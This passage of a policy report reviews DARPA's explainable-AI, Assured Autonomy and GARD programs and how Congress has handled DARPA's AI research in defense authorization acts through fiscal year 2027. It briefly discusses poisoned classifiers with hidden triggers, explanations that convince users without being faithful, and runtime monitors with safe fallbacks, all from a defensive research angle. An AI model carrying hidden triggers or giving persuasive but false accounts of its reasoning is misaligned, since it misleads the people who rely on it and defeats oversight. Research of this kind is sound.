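Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used an XAI tool to look for poisoned classifiers, a problem closer to defense. An attacker has trained these classifiers to give wrong answers whenever a hidden trigger appears. According to slides from a National Academies event in July 2021, a person using the tool did better than the automated systems of September 2020 did alone. The comparison supports using explanations to help specialists inspect classifiers, as they have more time than a soldier in the field.

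### Why a convincing explanation can be false

An explanation can satisfy a user without describing what the system did. Gunning and Aha mention one method with this risk. Researchers train a second network to generate explanations, much as networks generate captions for pictures, without identifying the features that the original network used.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "tank" because most of the tanks in its training pictures stood under cloudy skies. A second network trained on human descriptions might explain that the vehicle has tracks and a turret. That would describe the picture accurately and persuade an analyst, but it would not be the reason for the classifier's label, and the classifier might miss a tank on a sunny day. Model induction has a similar weakness, because the simpler model may match the original only on the inputs that researchers tried.

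Errors can also enter when researchers translate a system's workings into everyday terms. Druce and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothing, but its input is pixels, and changing some pixels isn't the same as changing a coat. Someone must also choose which of many true causes to mention. If flowers die for lack of water, people blame the gardener and not the Queen of England, although either could have watered them. Researchers had no general way to automate that choice.

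XAI's measures differ in how well they catch a false explanation. The analyst in the tank example would probably rate the explanation as satisfying. But if asked to predict the classifier's answers on new photographs, the same analyst would expect it to find tanks in sunshine and would often be wrong. *GANterfactual*, a study of explanations for people without medical training, reports a real case of trust without understanding. Participants who used LIME, a common method that highlights influential parts of an image, trusted the AI about as much as those who saw counterfactual images, but understood it significantly less well.

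Other experiments had mixed results on whether explanations improve decisions. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a test in which clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the AI's estimate. Adding explanations reduced the error slightly further, but not by a statistically significant amount, and some participants got worse. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by accepting its answer.

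In other settings, people accept an AI's answer too readily. A survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's suggestion, whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint performance of person and machine. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites an analysis of 89 experiments, which found that transparency improved error rates, speed and trust but might also increase reliance on systems that were wrong.

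The effort of checking an explanation may account for some of this variation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people valued explanations more when the task was hard and the explanation easy to understand. A busy operator who finds an explanation harder to check than the decision has little reason to read it. Highnam said explanations would show users "how much to trust" a system. That was a reasonable hope, but whether they do depends heavily on the user, the task and the time available.

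### Assured Autonomy

Assured Autonomy dealt with safety more directly. DARPA's announcement of the program, carried by the trade publication I-Connect007, gave driverless vehicles and drones as examples. In his answer to Heinrich, Highnam said the program's techniques, including formal verification, simulation-based testing and new methods of design and learning, would "guarantee safety properties in uncertain environments."

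Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system can't break a stated rule, given certain assumptions. For example, a car traveling at 20 meters per second that can slow by 5 meters per second each second needs 40 meters to stop, which is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate. Engineers could prove that if the car always starts braking at least 40 meters from an obstacle, it will stop in time. Unlike a road test, the proof covers every case that meets the assumptions.

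If the road is wet and the brakes work half as well, the car needs 80 meters. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies. It also assumes that the car detects the obstacle, and a neural network usually does the detecting. Engineers can state a braking rule in numbers, but they can't define exactly, in pixels, everything that counts as a pedestrian or a stop sign, which is why they use machine learning for detection.

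Simulation helps engineers find the situations where such a system fails. They can run a virtual car through thousands of combinations of weather, traffic and lighting, including some too dangerous to try on a road. However, a long series of successful runs doesn't prove that the next one will succeed, and a simulator may leave out a condition that would cause a failure, such as a sticker on a sign.

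DARPA therefore wanted "continual assurance", meaning checks that continue while the system runs and learns. A monitor might detect that the wheels are slipping, or that camera images no longer resemble the training data, and then slow the car or switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Under this approach, engineers expect the learning component to fail sometimes. Safety then depends on detecting the problem in time and having a safe fallback, which is easier to provide for a car, because it can stop, than for an aircraft in flight.

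Highnam's "guarantee" would thus cover particular rules under particular assumptions, not safe behavior in general, as a senator might have supposed. In his answer, he didn't name the rules or the vehicles, or say how often a monitor could raise a false alarm before it became useless. Heinrich could have asked about each of these without following the mathematics.

### GARD and the programs that followed

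GARD addressed the weakness shown by the panda and stop sign examples. *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (SoS-VO, 2021), a set of slides, lists the program's aims as developing a theory of how machine learning can resist deception, building defenses based on that theory, and finding ways to evaluate them. Evaluation mattered because a defense designed against one known attack may fail against another. Miller reported in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* (2022) that DARPA had released some of the tools to the public.

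In March 2024 Turek announced that DARPA had passed capabilities from GARD to the Chief Digital and AI Office, according to ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024). DARPA and JAIC, the office's predecessor, had only begun to discuss this kind of handover in 2019. The handover is clearer evidence of success than a count of programs, but it doesn't show that any military system became harder to fool. Showing that would require testing attacks on the same system before and after it adopted the defenses.

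DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* promised a software library at the end of the XAI program, and researchers have since collected the program's results in a public toolkit. However, most of the work was on image classifiers and game-playing agents, and it predates today's large language models.

DARPA has continued to work on the same problems. In 2022 it invited proposals for ANSR, a program to combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, partly because engineers can check explicit rules more easily than a network's internal values. Through AI Quantified, DARPA is looking for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do. Through SABER, it is building a team to attack military AI systems and find their weaknesses under realistic conditions. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control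 and resistance to attack, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation.

### What DARPA reported back

DARPA does not appear to have told the committee at a hearing how XAI turned out. The program ended in 2021, and it was not one of the two examples of AI Next that Tompkins gave the next year. Highnam did include Assured Autonomy in his 2021 written statement. The GARD handover came two years after Tompkins testified, and DARPA sent no witness in May 2026.

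DARPA also describes its work in the budget documents it sends to Congress each year, but these can include many plans and few findings. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists tasks for a program on machine learning for radio signals, such as testing "preliminary performance" on four problems, without giving scores. For performance measures, the document refers readers back to the same lists of accomplishments and plans.

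DARPA had designed the measures for XAI at the start, so once the program ended, the committee could have asked how much accuracy the explainable systems had lost, if any, and whether people made better decisions with explanations than without them.

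## DARPA's AI work in the defense authorization acts

Congress can pass laws requiring the reports that DARPA did not volunteer at hearings. NDAA provisions often begin in a bill from SASC or its House counterpart. Other senators can propose amendments on the floor, and leaders of the two committees then usually negotiate a final text for both chambers to pass. Only that text becomes law. SASC's AI provisions have mostly concerned the Defense Department as a whole. When the committee singled out DARPA, it tended to address hiring, quantum computing or hardware.

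### Section 238 and the division of labor

SASC was working on the coordination of military AI before either AI Next or JAIC existed. Its report on the fiscal year 2019 bill, *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), came out on June 5 and lists a section 226 on "joint artificial intelligence research, development, and transition activities". The Defense Department created JAIC later that month. In the final act, which President Trump signed in August, the section on joint AI activities is number 238.

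Section 238 required the department to develop and mature AI and move it into operational use. According to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018), the secretary of defense had one year to designate a senior official to coordinate the development and demonstration of AI and machine learning. The section also called for a strategic plan, according to CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018).

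The section's definition of AI, reproduced in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, is very broad. It covers any set of techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task", and any software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals. This suits coordination, because officials want to find every useful AI project, but it is less suitable for tracking spending, because any project that uses machine learning at all counts as AI.

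In practice, the law affected JAIC more than DARPA. The department gave JAIC much of the coordination work, while DARPA still chose its own research. The main change for DARPA was that an office now existed to receive the results of its finished projects. However, seven months after the act became law, JAIC and DARPA had not yet chosen any programs to hand over.

### The DARPA programs that SASC singled out

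In its 2018 report, SASC also addressed individual DARPA programs. Reports on the bill contain "budget items", entries in which the committee explains changes it wants to the requested funding. One covers Blackjack, a DARPA project to build a network of small satellites, and another covers the agency's work on a guided round that could defend ships. A separate entry covers Gremlins, DARPA's plan for drones that an aircraft could launch and recover in flight.

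No heading in the research part of the report mentions DARPA's explainable AI program, then a year old, or any other DARPA AI program. AI Next could not have appeared because DARPA announced it three months later.

The lack of a budget line for AI was therefore only a partial obstacle. The committee could still have directed money to a single program, such as XAI or Assured Autonomy, or asked about it, as it did with satellites and drones. Hardware may be easier to single out because a senator can ask whether an aircraft caught the drone, whereas progress in explaining a neural network is harder to define.

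### More money for DARPA in fiscal year 2022

In 2021 SASC proposed an increase of over $500 million for DARPA in its bill for fiscal year 2022. This was about a seventh of the agency's budget, and more than DARPA had requested for all its AI research two years earlier. In its summary of the bill, the committee mentioned quantum computing and university research as purposes of the increase, but not AI.

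Some of the money could have reached AI anyway, since universities had received about a third of DARPA's AI funding in fiscal year 2018. But the NDAA's funding tables list program elements, so they show an AI share only if the committee labels part of an increase "artificial intelligence".

A figure in SASC's bill is also only a proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 NDAA* compares the stages for the military's research accounts, two of which show how far the result could move in either direction:

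| Research account, in billions of dollars | Request | House bill | SASC bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 12.80 | 13.41 | 13.11 | 13.31 |
| Navy | 22.64 | 23.18 | 23.77 | 23.10 |

SASC wanted $1.13 billion more than the request for Navy research, and the final act authorized $0.46 billion more, about 40 percent of the increase SASC wanted. For Army research, the final act authorized $0.2 billion more than SASC proposed. DARPA is funded from a third account, for defense-wide research, which it shares with other agencies. The Congressional Research Service lists that account among those with the biggest increases in the final act, so its funding at least moved in the direction SASC wanted. Across all accounts, Congress authorized $117.7 billion for research, development and testing, 5.1 percent more than the request.

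The appropriators still had to provide the money, and the two chambers disagreed about how much DARPA should get. Inside Quantum Technology's *FY22 Budget Outlook* reports that the Senate sought a 12 percent increase for the agency, to just under $4 billion, while the House proposed no increase, a difference of roughly $430 million. The Senate's proposal included $60 million above the request for quantum computing at DARPA.

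University research was one of the purposes SASC had mentioned. The armed services fund much of it through University Research Initiatives, a program separate from DARPA's. The department requested $66.89 million for the Army's part of the program, and the final NDAA authorized $96.98 million, 45 percent more, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU 2021). For the Navy's part, the department requested $117.44 million and the NDAA authorized $167.45 million.

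AIP reported that the Senate's spending proposal would have raised the program's funding across the Army, Navy and Air Force by 52 percent, to $665 million. The House would have cut it by 14 percent, which works out to a total of about $376 million. The program could therefore have shrunk even with a large increase authorized, and the same would have applied to any increase authorized for DARPA's AI research.

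### Pay and metrics

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), had one section in its research part with DARPA in the title. Section 211 proposed a higher limit on basic pay for certain DARPA employees. This could matter for AI because DARPA is always replacing its program managers, and in AI it competes for staff with companies that can pay far more than the government. Better pay might improve the research without Congress having to choose the projects.

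Section 214 of the bill concerned "artificial intelligence metrics", which sounds like a solution to the senators' lack of a benchmark for AI Next in the hearings. The final act includes a version of it as section 226, in which Congress told the secretary of defense to review possible uses of AI in the department and to set performance objectives and metrics for adopting it.

These metrics measured the use of AI, so they could show that the Army was using more AI to schedule repairs, but not whether DARPA's research had worked. To find that out, Congress would have had to ask for measures of research results, such as those DARPA had designed for XAI.

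### Senator Schatz's amendment

In July 2025 Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who was not a member of SASC, tried to give DARPA a specific AI research task by submitting amendment 2900 to the Senate's NDAA for fiscal year 2026. The amendment's text appears in the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence Reliability Research for Defense*.

Within 90 days of the act becoming law, DARPA's director would have had to work with other agencies to identify the fundamental research needed to test AI models more thoroughly before anyone deploys them. The amendment gave examples:

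- methods for analyzing a model's internal workings
- methods for detecting hidden behaviors that could compromise a mission, such as those of a poisoned classifier
- protection against physical tampering and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from, for example, the amount of power a chip uses

By the same date, the director would have had to start work on better ways to assess reliability, on hardware security, and on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this last field try to identify which computations inside a neural network produce its behavior. The field has the same aim as DARPA's XAI program but focuses more on what the network is doing than on what a user finds helpful.

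DARPA would have had to share its results with other scientists unless the results were classified or sharing them would harm national security. It would also have had to send Congress a report within a year, with its findings and recommendations for further research. The subcommittee had not obtained such a deadline at its hearings from 2019 to 2022.

The amendment otherwise required little. It provided no money and set no standard for what counted as a more reliable model. DARPA was already funding related research through AI Quantified and SABER, so the director might have met the first deadline largely by listing existing work. The report was the part most likely to give Congress new information.

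The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", a routine step that keeps an amendment available without scheduling a vote. Its contents could still have been added to the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, SASC's chairman, Roger Wicker, proposed a substitute on September 4 that combined the committee's bill with additional provisions, and the Senate considered dozens of floor amendments before passing the bill by 77 votes to 20 on October 9. The leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiated the final text, which they released on December 8. Schatz's instruction to DARPA did not become law.

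### What Congress enacted for fiscal year 2026

The final defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 supported AI research. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists section 224, in which Congress directed the secretary of defense to establish one or more institutes for AI research and development for national security. Section 1535 provides for a steering committee on advanced AI. Other provisions concern security, pilot programs and the use of commercial AI.

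The institutes could end up studying the questions in Schatz's amendment, and the secretary could involve DARPA in setting up the institutes. But Congress gave the job to the secretary, while Schatz would have given it to DARPA's director. This affects whom senators can hold responsible. The amendment would have let them ask DARPA's director why a report was late, but under section 224 their questions go first to the secretary, who is responsible for the whole department.

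That year, SASC asked DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, for action on quantum computing rather than AI. DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative tests whether companies' designs could lead to a useful quantum computer. According to *Defense Policy Update*, a newsletter from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the committee called on Winchell to make sure that the initiative evaluated the competing approaches comprehensively and to examine budget restrictions that might hold the technology back.

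SASC's request for an evaluation of quantum computers is a good model for a request about AI because the committee specified what the evaluation should cover and left DARPA to judge which machine was best. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee went further in a draft for the next NDAA, which would require the Defense Department to have a policy of using DARPA's quantum tests to guide its purchases. A similar provision for AI might require the department to use DARPA's work on robustness when deciding whether a commercial model is safe to buy.

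### The bill for fiscal year 2027

SASC approved its fiscal year 2027 bill by 18 votes to 9 on June 10, 2026, three weeks after the hearing at which DARPA had no witness. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has sixteen section titles that include the words "artificial intelligence", none of which mentions DARPA. The only section title that names the agency is that of section 223, which again concerns recruitment and covers DARPA's special authority to hire experts in science and engineering.

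Most of the bill's AI sections concern how the Defense Department buys, protects and uses AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill describes a department-wide system for deploying AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) and security standards for those agents. The committee also wants an assessment of whether soldiers who rely on AI are losing essential skills. The parts of the summary on AI and emerging threats do not mention DARPA.

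One provision could nevertheless increase demand for DARPA's research. SASC wants to write into law the department's process for reviewing autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, including requirements for validation and testing, standards for human judgment, and a central collection of incident reports. If the provision became law, reviewers would need methods for validating systems that learn, even if the law didn't specify a source for them. DARPA has funded research on such methods since its Assured Autonomy program.

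On July 14, a Senate motion to limit debate and take up the FY2027 defense authorization bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes required (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22, after attaching an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists another motion to take up the Senate bill on July 27.

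In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's version with the Senate Armed Services Committee's, not with a bill passed by the Senate. On November 17, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged lawmakers to finish the bill, but they had not done so by early December.

Such a delay is not unusual. Since fiscal year 1977, Congress has enacted the defense authorization an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, which in 2026 would have been mid-November. Without waiting for the authorization, the appropriators published their own bill in November. It would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for defense and intelligence, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

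### Should Congress direct DARPA's research by law?

The first reason for doing so is that senators learned little by other means. A statutory deadline doesn't depend on which senators attend a hearing or whether DARPA sends a witness, and it still applies when the director changes. There may also be research that the country needs but nobody has a strong reason to fund. For example, a company selling an AI model to the military has some interest in finding hidden faults in it, but less interest in publishing a method that would let the customer find them.

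The case for DARPA's independence rests largely on its history. In 2019 the agency attributed its success to its autonomy and flexibility. A law is much harder to change than a program, and members of Congress may favor research that benefits their own states.

AI Next is a good argument for flexibility. If Congress had accepted DARPA's account of the three waves in 2018 and ordered it to spend a fixed sum each year on third-wave systems, DARPA would have had to keep funding them after large language models arrived, until Congress changed the law. Schatz's amendment carried a smaller risk of the same kind because it named mechanistic interpretability, a promising line of research that may not be the best way to make AI reliable.

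However, this argument is much stronger against a law that specifies the research than against one that requires a report. DARPA can abandon a method and still tell Congress why. A report on abandoned methods could be especially useful, since other agencies could avoid funding the same mistake.

A reporting requirement would still need careful limits. If DARPA still had about 250 programs and 70 percent of them involved AI, a law that used section 238's definition and required results from all of the agency's "AI research" could cover about 175 programs. DARPA would spend much time on paperwork, and senators would receive more than they could read. A request limited to reliability, as Schatz's was, would be easier for both.

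Congress can also enforce a deadline without withholding research money. In section 355 of the 2027 bill, SASC would restrict the Air Force secretary's travel funds until the committee receives a briefing on a project at Lincoln Laboratory, a military research center. The committee could similarly restrict travel funds for the under secretary who oversees DARPA if an AI report were late.
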